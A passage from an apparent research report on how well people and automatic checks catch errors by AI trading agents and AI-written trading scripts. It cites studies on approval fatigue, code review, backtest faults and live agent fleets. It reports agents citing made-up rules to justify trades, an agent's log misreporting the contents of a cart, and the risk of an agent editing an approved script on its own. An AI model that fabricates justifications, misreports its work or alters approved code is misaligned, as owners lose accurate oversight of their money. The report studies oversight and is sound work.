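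Another group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each broad category of action, such as spending money. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

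Yan assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions. In the group that approved everything, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, which looks more like a welcome favor than a mistake. Ordering 200 shares when the customer asked for $200 worth is a much clearer error.

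In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent, and some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. Stronger programmers did better, but people who often delegated work to agents did not. After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the check worked.

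### Prompts that people learn to click through

Repeated warnings lose their effect even when no AI is involved. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to study how people responded to warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, participants became much less likely to heed warnings about risky app permissions. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

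Anthropic measured a similar decline among 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

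Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Still, the commands were much more obviously wrong than most mistaken orders would be.

In the published counts, people were less likely to catch a dangerous command if the automatic check had also missed it. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Littlewood and Rushby warned about this kind of overlap. Requiring approval from both people and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

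These catch rates can replace the 80% in the earlier example, where an agent makes 25 wrong orders a year.

| Who checked what | Share caught | Wrong orders getting through, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammographers in clinical work | 70% | 7 or 8 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 60% | 10 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, hidden code faults | 39% | 15 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 14% | 22 |
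| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 24 |

*None of these people were checking trades, so the last column is only an illustration.*

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but also says that most requests are probably safe. If 3% of the commands were bad, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. If a trading agent got one order in 200 wrong, a perfect approver would approve 99.5% of orders and someone who clicked through without reading would approve 100%, so a broker could hardly tell the two apart from their approval rates.

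Planted errors are much more informative because the experimenter knows which requests users should reject. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore better evidence of inattention than its 97%. The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one just because they prefer another approach.

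The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, since a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but it works poorly for a market order that fills within a second.

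### What improves detection and what only adds clicks

Showing the approver fewer and riskier orders should help, given the evidence on rare targets and repeated requests. In the earlier example, 500 hard orders contained 20 of the agent's 25 mistakes. If the approver sees only those 500 orders, one in 25 is wrong instead of one in 200, and the reading time falls from 42 hours a year to about four. The other five mistakes are placed without review, so orders that skip approval need a low size limit.

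People also rely less on a machine's advice if they decide before seeing it, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. A customer could enter "buy, Ford, about $200" before opening the agent's proposal, and ordinary code could then compare the two. If the agent proposed buying 200 shares, the code would show the expected cost of $200 beside the actual cost of $2,400. This takes nearly as much work as placing the order by hand, so it makes most sense for large or unusual orders. It also works only if the customer already has a particular order in mind, and a customer who asked the agent to find trades may not have one.

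Reading the order on the broker's own screen guards against errors in the agent's log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One person asked for pizza and side dishes and believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two.

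Planted errors could train people as well as test them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was giving them short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms. A broker could run a similar drill with fake orders that its software would never send, but the benefit is uncertain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Allowing a few seconds to undo an approval might also help with hasty clicks.

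Seeing an agent fail makes people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for trading, a customer who has just caught a bad order may check the next one carefully and become careless again soon afterward.

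More explanation often adds reading without improving decisions. After two rounds of studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old screen. Explanations help when they make the answer easy to verify, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For example, a line reading "200 shares × $12 = $2,400" makes an order easier to verify than a paragraph on Ford's prospects would.

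### Investors make mistakes too

An imperfect approval gate may still be better than a customer trading alone. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 US households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Odean, 1998) studied 10,000 accounts and found that investors sold 14.8% of the winning positions they could have sold, but only 9.8% of the losing ones. The winners they sold later did better than the losers they kept.

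These are mistakes of judgment, and an approval gate gives customers a chance to make them again. Someone who hates to sell at a loss can reject a sale that their own instructions call for. If an agent follows a sensible plan, removing the gate could improve results. This supports Robinhood's argument about discipline, although agents' unstable choices in the earlier experiments weaken it.

Barber and Odean's results are also a reason not to make trading easier. A tedious approval step might help some customers by discouraging trades, regardless of how many errors it catches.

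Neither study measured how often people enter the wrong ticker or quantity when they trade by hand. Without that figure, nobody can say whether an agent with a 0.5% error rate is worse at placing orders than its owner.

### Whether having money at stake helps

None of these experiments measured how often people catch an AI agent's wrong orders when their own money is at stake. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could earn only a bonus of five pence for each correct result, and those in Yan's study spent imaginary money.

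People might check more carefully if they could lose their savings. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards made people less likely to miss rare targets. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. But many retail customers are not experts, and the mammographers missed 30% of cancers in clinical work despite the stakes. Bank staff have approved wrong orders and payments involving real money. AllPath's operator did issue vetoes, but they come from a single live system.

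A broker could measure the miss rate directly by inserting one wrong order into each volunteer's normal stream of proposals. If the volunteer approved it, the broker would block it. With 1,000 volunteers, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The wrong order would have to come after enough sound ones, because volunteers would probably be most careful in the first week.

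## Studies of generated trading code and of what review finds

Approving each order takes attention all year, and the experiments on approvers suggest that attention fades. A generated script needs close attention mainly at the start because, as Zhang and colleagues noted, the model's randomness affects only the writing of the code. The owner can then review fixed code, save each version and limit what it can do.

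However, one fault missed in review can affect every order. The earlier comparison used a 0.5% chance that a script still has such a fault after review. Before review, model-written strategies seem to be wrong far more often, so a reviewer may have to catch nearly all the faulty ones to reach 0.5%.

### How often the code trades as asked

In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) tested whether models write the strategy a trader describes. They built 800 trading programs from standard parts, such as entry signals, position sizes and stops, and had a language model describe each one in trader's slang. The model under test then had to turn the description back into code. The researchers ran the original program and the model's version on the same two years of Bitcoin prices, in 15-minute bars (a bar summarizes the prices in one interval), and compared their actions bar by bar.

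Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 200 of the tasks, and all of its programs ran. In 57.5% of tasks, its program behaved exactly like the original. In 27.5%, the two programs differed on more than a tenth of the bars in which either held or called for a position, with no error message. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, failed silently in 71% of the same tasks.

If a customer's script had a 27.5% chance of being wrong, a review that caught half of all faulty scripts would leave about 16% of the approved ones faulty. To reduce that to 0.5%, the review would have to catch 98.7% of faulty scripts. But these strategies were harder than most retail instructions, since each combined a signal with up to three rules for limiting risk. An instruction like "Buy $100 of ROAR after a 2% fall" leaves much less to get wrong. Some mismatches may also come from ambiguous descriptions, and a silent failure may not affect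 every order.

The high rate makes the reviewer's job easier in one way. People miss rare targets, and an approver may see only one wrong order in 200, but someone reviewing a complicated script has good reason to expect a fault.

Running the code is an easy way to expose many faults. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models write 400 strategies, most of them taken from public sites such as Reddit. Only 0.3% of first attempts failed to compile, but 26.8% crashed during the backtest and 17.8% ran without placing a trade. When the models were given their errors and could try again up to ten times, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved its success rate from 75.8% to 97.5%.

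That 97.5% probably overstates how many strategies were right, because the final check was a language model reading the code. Wang and colleagues gave the same judge the 200 programs by Claude Opus 5.5, along with the instructions, and it passed all of them, including the 55 silent failures. It rejected all seven programs that the researchers had paired with the wrong instructions, so it could detect when a program implemented a different strategy, but it missed errors in how programs implemented the requested one. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode off, and a newer model might do better.

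### A backtest that uses tomorrow's news

The best-known fault in backtests is using future data. Suppose a customer asks for a rule that buys at the open on strong days and sells at the close, and the model writes a script that buys on every day whose close is above its open. The script uses future data because the close isn't known at the open. The corrected script buys only if the previous day closed above its open.

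| Day | Open | Close | Change | Script using today's close | Script using yesterday's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | +2 | Buys, +2 | No earlier day |
| 2 | 102 | 101 | −1 | Stays out | Buys, −1 |
| 3 | 101 | 103 | +2 | Buys, +2 | Stays out |
| 4 | 103 | 102 | −1 | Stays out | Buys, −1 |
| 5 | 102 | 104 | +2 | Buys, +2 | Stays out |
| 6 | 104 | 103 | −1 | Stays out | Buys, −1 |
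| Total | | | +3 | +6 | −3 |

The first script earns 6 in the backtest because it uses each day's close, which is in the price file but would not be known at the open of a real trading day. The corrected version uses the previous day's prices and loses 3, although buying every day would have gained 3. The two versions differ only in whether the comparison reads `close[t] > open[t]` or `close[t-1] > open[t-1]`, and both lines look reasonable.

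The fault can be harder to spot when a script uses two time scales. Some of the programs in Wang and colleagues' study traded on 15-minute bars but also read longer bars that had not yet finished. With hourly bars, a script doing this at 10:15 would be using the price at 11:00. The researchers' test engine catches this because it reveals prices one bar at a time and raises an error if the code tries to read a later one. By contrast, *BacktestBench* (2026) notes that AutoPrep, a general system for preparing data, lacks the time logic needed to keep future data out.

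### Other faults that look like working code

Some silent failures involved rules that could never take effect. A breakout rule buys when the price rises above its highest level over, say, the past 20 bars. If the code includes the current bar among the 20, the price can never exceed the maximum, so the script never buys. Another program moved its stop on every bar. If a customer buys at $12 with a stop 5% below the purchase price, the script should sell at $11.40. If the code recalculates the stop from the latest close, the stock can fall 1% per bar for 20 bars, to about $9.80, without triggering a sale.

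Ignoring trading costs can make a losing strategy look harmless. The original programs in *MintEval* were random combinations of rules with no particular edge. With costs of 0.06% per fill, the median program lost 35.1% over two years, and 8.9% of programs made money. Without costs, the median loss was 0.6%, and 47.8% were profitable. A customer who left out costs and tried a few such programs would soon find one that seemed to work.

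Unit mistakes are easy to make because programs usually store dollars, shares and percentages as plain numbers. The line `buy("F", 200)` may mean 200 shares or $200, depending on the function. A script meant to buy after a 2% fall will never buy if it stores falls as fractions, such as 0.025 for 2.5%, and compares them with 2.

A time-zone error can go unnoticed for months. US stock exchanges open at 9:30 a.m. in New York, which is 14:30 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter and 13:30 in summer. A script set to trade at 14:30 UTC works in a January test but trades an hour late once daylight saving time starts in March.

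Missing error handling does the most damage when something outside the script fails. If a data service returns zero for a missing price, the script computes a 100% fall and treats it as a buy signal. ATL's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation for a tool that connects agents to Robinhood accounts, describes a simple defense in which code outside the model rejects any order that lacks a usable quote.

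### A retry that buys twice

Suppose a script sends an order for 100 shares. The broker accepts it, but the reply gets lost. After ten seconds without a reply, the script sends the order again. The broker accepts that one too, and the account now holds 200 shares.

The fix is the unique key described earlier, in this case an order identifier that the script creates before the first attempt and sends with every retry:

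```
order_id = new_unique_id()
save_to_disk(order_id)
repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = send_order(order_id, "buy", "F", 100)
    if reply arrived: stop
```

The broker then ignores the repeat, and the account holds 100 shares. Saving the identifier to disk lets the script reuse it after crashing halfway through and restarting. If the first line were inside the loop, each attempt would get a new identifier and the account would again end up with 200 shares, so a reviewer has to notice where that line is.

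At a broker that doesn't reject orders with a repeated identifier, such as tastytrade, the script must also search the account's orders for the identifier before each retry. An ordinary backtest won't reveal a mistake in the retry code, because its simulated broker always replies. To test that code, the tester needs a fake broker that accepts an order and then drops the reply.

### What human reviewers find

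Experienced programmers find roughly half the faults in code they review. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites an estimate that reviews catch 60% of defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that programmers reviewing their own code caught more than half of the defects when they read no more than 200 lines an hour.

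In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. Those working without AI found a median of 50% of the issues in a program.

Many of the problems that reviewers find would not affect trades. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects found in industrial and student reviews, and about 75% made the code harder to understand or change but had no effect on what the software visibly did. A review may therefore produce many comments and still miss a fault that affects orders.

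Reviewers also find less in longer code. In a Cisco Systems study that ended in 2006 and covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers, the number of defects found per line dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. CMCrossroads, a site for software developers that published the results, gave 400 lines as the absolute maximum for one review. The study counted only the defects reviewers found, so longer changes might have contained fewer per line, but fatigue is a more likely explanation. A script for the ROAR rule should fit well within 200 lines. Reading it at the recommended pace would take under an hour, compared with 42 hours to approve 5,000 orders.

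The order of the files also affects which defects reviewers find. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, moved a faulty file from first to last in a review. This cut the odds of finding one of two types of defect by 64% but did not affect the other. If half the reviewers would find the defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. A reviewer should therefore start with the code that sends orders.

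### What a second model adds

AI reviewers are much faster and cheaper than people, but their reported miss rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, depending on the faults. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of benchmark programs that contained a planted bug. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, they rejected 14% to 16% of the correct programs.

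Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 code changes by AI agents that had passed a project's existing tests. They used stricter tests and a further check to classify 55 of the changes as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the code and run its own tests, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. It rejected only two of the 35 correct changes at each setting. If one change in six is wrong before review, the high-effort review would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%, for about 12 cents per review.

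The 45% may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have called for the behavior that the stricter tests checked. A trading script has the same problem if nobody has written down whether to measure a 2% fall from yesterday's close or today's open, because the reviewer can't know which version is wrong.

Models have more trouble recognizing faults that depend on subject knowledge than standard programming errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests on small functions with one planted bug each. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Detection of bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. All five reviews of `interpolate_rate` missed its wrong interpolation method and raised a concern about sorting instead. A stop that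 moves with the latest close is a similar fault, since the code is reasonable in general and wrong only for this strategy.

In larger projects, AI reviewers have found few of the problems that people raise. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 proposed changes to open-source projects. The models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. Human reviewers often comment on readability, so the models may have found a larger share of the faults that affect how the code behaves. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that AI reviewers scored 15 times lower on large changes than on small ones, on a measure that combines finding issues and avoiding false reports.

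An AI review can also narrow what a person looks at. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, some developers started from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the planted issues on average. These developers also finished with a median of 50% of the issues, adding very little to ChatGPT's list. They mostly examined the lines it had mentioned and saved no time. One issue that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, a mistake similar to confusing dollars with shares. ChatGPT has improved since, but a person should probably still read the script first and then ask a model what they missed.

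### What tests and automatic checks add

Passing tests does not show that code is right. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 changes by 39 AI agents, all of which had passed a benchmark's original tests. The cases missing from a trading script's tests are likely to be unusual days, such as those with a stock split or a trading halt.

The tests may also be wrong, especially if a model writes them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for one project. Fifteen introduced errors, which were fixed before the code was saved to the project's history. Eight were in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update a test after a correct change. A wrong test that fails draws attention, but if the model gets the rule wrong and writes both the code and the test to match, the test will pass. The customer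 should work out some expected results by hand, such as the loss of 3 in the six-day example.

Type checkers and other static analysis tools look for certain faults without running the program. In *QuantCode-Bench*, 7.8% of first attempts failed because the code called a feature that did not exist or used the wrong settings for one, and a static tool could flag many of these. A programmer can also define dollars and shares as separate types, so that the checker rejects a line that mixes them. Neither method would catch `close[t]` used in place of `close[t-1]`, because both are valid prices. None of these studies measured how much static analysis adds once a trading script has been backtested.

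### Approving code one cannot read

Many retail customers can't program, and people who can't program seem to check generated code least. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 "vibe coders", people who create software by describing it to an AI. About 45% of the professional developers said they always check the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check had no programming background. Respondents without that background were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code, although they knew as well as the professionals that AI code can look right and be wrong.

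A plain-language explanation helps only partly. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of an AI's data analyses. The researchers warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and paid bonuses to those who found the most. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to see. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. When the researchers laid out the steps more clearly for a second group, eight of nine noticed. When they also listed alternative methods, only four of nine did. The groups were tiny, but the results fit the earlier finding that approvers tend to overlook what a plan leaves out.

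Being able to program doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch bugs either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers, and all but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This doesn't show how often it happens, because developers were counted even if they had done it only once. Developers who said they read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

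A customer who can't read the script can still check what it does. Several of Virk and Liu's participants asked for concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. For the ROAR rule, the script could easily print each day's closing price, the percentage change and whether it would have bought. The customer could then check 20 or 30 days with a calculator, including some when the stock fell by almost exactly 2%.

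The customer can also compare two programs, using the method of *MintEval*. The customer gives the same written rule to models from two developers, runs both scripts on the same prices and checks every day on which their orders differ. Each difference points to a fault in one script or a gap in the rule. The comparison won't reveal an error if both models misread the rule in the same way.

### What reading the code cannot settle

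Even a perfect review covers only the text of the script, but the orders also depend on things outside it, such as data that arrives later. If a $12 stock splits two for one, its price drops to about $6 and each shareholder has twice as many shares. A script that buys after large drops in the raw price would treat the split as a 50% fall and buy. A careful reviewer may think of splits, but nobody can list every unusual input, and Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could check every possible script.

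The broker may also do something the script doesn't expect, such as filling only 60 of 100 shares, halting trading in the stock or renaming a field in its API. If the script assumes it bought all 100 shares and later tries to sell them, a cash account will reject the order, leaving the customer with the 60.

Most scripts also rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. If an update switches a price library from raw closing prices to prices adjusted for dividends, the reviewed code will compute different price falls even though it hasn't changed. Fixing the exact version of each library prevents this, but the data service behind the library can still change.

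Finally, the script that runs may not be the one that was approved. The customer may ask a model for a small fix, or an agent with access to the computer's files may edit the script on its own. Installation can also go wrong, as in 2012, when Knight Capital's loss followed an incomplete rollout of new code. A simple defense is to store a hash of the approved file and have a separate program block any file whose hash differs. This works only if the agent cannot change that program or the stored hash.

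### From a written rule to a live account

Professional trading firms have dealt with these problems for years, and many of their precautions also work for one customer. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, published in March 2015, lists practices for firms that use trading algorithms. It is guidance for FINRA's member firms and does not bind retail customers. Adapted to the ROAR script, it suggests an audit in six steps:

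1. Write down the rule and read the script against it. The rule should specify that the 2% fall starts from yesterday's close, that the script buys at most once a day, and that it stops when there is less than $100 in cash. FINRA recommends a similar summary, so that supervisors can understand what an algorithm is for without starting from the code.
2. Test the script on cases with known answers, including a missing price, a stock split and a lost reply from the broker. Then run a backtest that includes trading costs and reveals prices one bar at a time. FINRA advises firms to keep testing independent of coding, so the model that wrote the script should not be the only source of tests.
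3. Save the tested version, with its hash and the versions of its libraries. FINRA tells firms to archive old versions so that they can retrieve them.
4. Paper trade, and compare every order with the written rule. This exposes faults that past data can hide, such as a wrong time zone or a close that is not yet available.
5. Set hard limits outside the script. This one never needs more than one $100 order a day, so a low cap costs nothing. FINRA also recommends a way to disable an algorithm in very few steps, and the customer should try it before they need it.
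6. Start with small live orders and watch the account closely. FINRA suggests a limited pilot that grows only as results confirm that the algorithm works.

ATL builds some of these steps into its software. By default, it reads the real account and has the broker review each proposed order, but sends none. When the operator turns execution on, the default cap is $25 per order, and the software never sells more shares than the account holds. If somebody enters an invalid cap, such as a negative number, the cap returns to $25 instead of switching off.

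Because a script repeats its behavior, the range of situations covered by paper trading and small live orders matters more than how long they last. A tester learns more from a day when the cash runs out or the broker rejects an order than from 50 ordinary purchases. Testing before release also exposed faults in AllPath, the trading agent mentioned earlier. But FINRA warns that a reasonable program of controls will not foresee every failure, so it asks firms to keep monitoring algorithms after launch.

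Any later change needs a new review, but not always a full one. If the customer changes the 2% threshold to 3%, rerunning the tests with new expected results may be enough. If a model makes the change, the customer should first compare the old and new files line by line, because the model may have rewritten other parts of the script.

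## Records from trading agents in live operation

Reviewing changes becomes a regular task when an agent can edit its own trading rules. *AllPath*, a study from October 2026, follows an agent that proposed rule changes each day after the market closed. Its operator had to approve each change for the first two and a half weeks, but for the next five weeks changes took effect without approval. Records like this lack the controls of an experiment, but they can reveal failures that experimenters didn't think to introduce.

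### An agent that edits its own rules

Tian Zhang, the study's first author, has run the agent since August 2026 in a paper account, which uses simulated money at live prices. Each strategy is a text file with a reason for owning a stock and a list of rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's condition is met, the code either places the order or sends it to Zhang for approval, depending on the file's settings. The system therefore resembles a generated script that the model keeps editing.

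Code, the agent and Zhang each do part of the checking. The code caps the size and number of orders. It accepts a change to a strategy only if the file still matches the one the agent worked from, the version number goes up, and nothing other than the version number, the reason and the rules differs. These checks prevent the agent from overwriting a more recent edit or extending its own permissions.

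The agent uses Claude Opus 5 to review its own work each night. It reads the day's trades, prices and strategies, writes a report, and may propose changes. The review is limited to 12 rounds of tool use by default, and none of its tools can place an order or approve a proposal.

Zhang handles questions of judgment, such as whether a stop is too close to the current price. He accepts or rejects each proposal on an approval screen.

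### With approval and without it

| | Approval required (August 11–27) | Automatic (August 27 – October 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by the code | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes or less |

*Figures from AllPath.*

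Both vetoes came after chip stocks had risen well above the prices at which the agent had planned to buy. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price, but Zhang believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for them to fall. Both proposals were properly written and broke no limit, so the code would not have blocked them. The vetoes show that a person can apply a view of the market that the agent lacks. They don't show that the view was right, because the study does not give the account's returns. With only six decisions, the long-run veto rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

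The code rejected none of the 56 changes in the automatic period, which shows only that they were in the permitted form, not that they were good. The agent added 19 rules in those weeks, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule for options, which the agent added to four strategies on August 31 and Zhang deleted on September 8. He may have removed some rules because he was reorganizing a strategy, so a removal doesn't prove that a rule was wrong.

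Zhang was therefore still reviewing the agent's rules, but about a week late. That may be soon enough for a rule that has not yet triggered, but if a rule triggers a share purchase on its second day, the money will already be spent when Zhang reviews it on the eighth day.

Zhang could also change strategies by chatting with the agent, and those changes needed his approval throughout. He approved 53 of the 57 proposed changes and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The approval rate is weak evidence about the agent's judgment, because Zhang took part in the conversations that produced the proposals.

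The study provides much less evidence on approving individual orders. Only 12 stock orders reached Zhang for approval, and he accepted 11. Most of the other orders came from rules that the code could carry out by itself. The agent recorded in a note that approval took about 20 to 120 minutes and that some prices had moved past their triggers by then. A rule to sell shares of the memory-chip maker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, or 1.1% less. A limit order at $1,050 would have prevented a sale at that price, though the shares might then have gone unsold.

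### Failures that passed every check

The most serious fault produced no error message. All four live strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, and the code monitored only active ones, so their stop-losses were off even though every screen displayed the strategies normally. A confirmation gate can't catch such an omission. Zhang found the fault by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label.

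In another case, the broker's server replied to some option orders with a code that normally means success, but without an order number. AllPath logged the orders as submitted, although they did not exist. Each of the five rules involved could trigger only once before a person reset it, so all five were used up on trades that never happened. Zhang noticed the problem while reading the log, and the software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

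The software also showed Zhang an order as filled at 4:27 on a Monday afternoon, when it had only been submitted. It was filled at 9:34 the next morning, so for 17 hours he believed he held a position he did not have. An approver who relies on such a screen could approve a second order that makes no sense given the actual holdings.

The agent's own review did catch one important fault. A strategy for the chipmaker Nvidia was supposed to stop buying once the shares reached 12% of the account, and its rule read `position_weight < 12`. But the software stored 12% as 0.12, so the condition was true for any possible holding and the cap had no effect. The agent proposed a correction, along with deleting a rule for buying on upward momentum, and Zhang approved the proposal. The screen let Zhang approve or reject only the whole proposal, so a customer who wanted only the repair would have had to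 reject it and ask again.

The study lists 20 incidents. Six arose in operation, one is a design decision that closed a known gap, and an independent reviewer caught the other 13 before release. The reviewer had instructions to attack the software as well as read the code. One test approved two pending changes in the wrong order, and the older change undid a stop that the newer one had tightened. Another made the same order execute twice. A third showed that a retry doubled the agent's nightly tool-use allowance.

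These examples support testing software as well as reading its code. Nobody knows how many faults remain, though, so 13 out of 20 is not a detection rate. Some failures in operation came from outside the reviewed code. When a program that AllPath needed to trade options disappeared from the computer, the system spent two and a half hours trying to close option positions after it had already sold the related shares.

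### What the approval screen shows

AllPath's approval card for an order shows the rule that triggered it, the price at that moment, the current price, the difference between them, and whether the market is open. For an order in dollars, it also estimates the number of shares. The study's example is an order for $2,000 of AMD, another chipmaker, under a rule to buy below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule triggered and $164.15 when the card appeared, a rise of 6.2%. The approver can see that the rule's condition no longer holds and that $2,000 now buys about 12.18 shares.

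For a strategy change, the card shows the agent's reason and a line-by-line comparison with the current file. The software recalculates the comparison each time someone opens the card, and it warns the approver if the file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal. An approval link sent in a notification works once and expires after 24 hours.

Much of this information comes from code and market data, not from the agent. The study did not test how many wrong orders people catch with the card. Zhang also helped design the system, so he knew what each field meant and had an unusual interest in reading the card. He had no money at risk in the paper account, which could have made him less careful or less anxious than an ordinary customer.

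### Thousands of agents with real money

DXRG, the company behind the earlier replay experiment, has also published records of two fleets of agents. The first traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, and an agent in each vault traded 12 tokens created for the event. Every agent used the same Qwen model and made a decision roughly every five minutes.

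No person approved the trades. As Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, owners could write instructions and set five sliders, for things like risk and trading activity, but could not choose individual trades. They could pause the agent or use an emergency control to sell everything. Code outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a list of permitted tokens and a limit on how poor a price the agent could accept. The agent could not withdraw funds.

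Before the launch, the company found that 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After it reworded the instructions, the share fell to 3%. In live trading, Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The test and live figures may not cover exactly the same errors, but they are reason not to assume that a fault fixed in testing will stay fixed.

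Small changes to the instructions also had large effects in testing. When the company moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of decisions that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Some agents then gave fees so much weight that they stopped trading. A customer who reorders a list of instructions could change an agent's behavior without meaning to.

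The company reports that 99.9% of valid transactions went through. That is a good result for the software that sends orders, but the figure excludes orders that the code rejected and doesn't measure whether the transactions were what the owners wanted. Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit, and the median vault returned about half the money put into it.

The fleet's trading records also contain evidence of the herding that Wang and Saxena simulated. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. The agents could not communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. In the largest wave of sales, 438 agents sold one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. If owners had needed to approve each order, the sales would probably have been more spread out, but many owners would have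 sold at much lower prices.

### Which controls worked

The second fleet traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Around 100 agents were active at a time, trading perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and have no expiry date. These contracts allow leverage, so a trader who puts up $1,000 at five times leverage gains or loses as much as someone holding $5,000 of the asset. A price move of about 20% against the trader would wipe out the $1,000, and the exchange closes the position shortly before that point, which is called liquidation.

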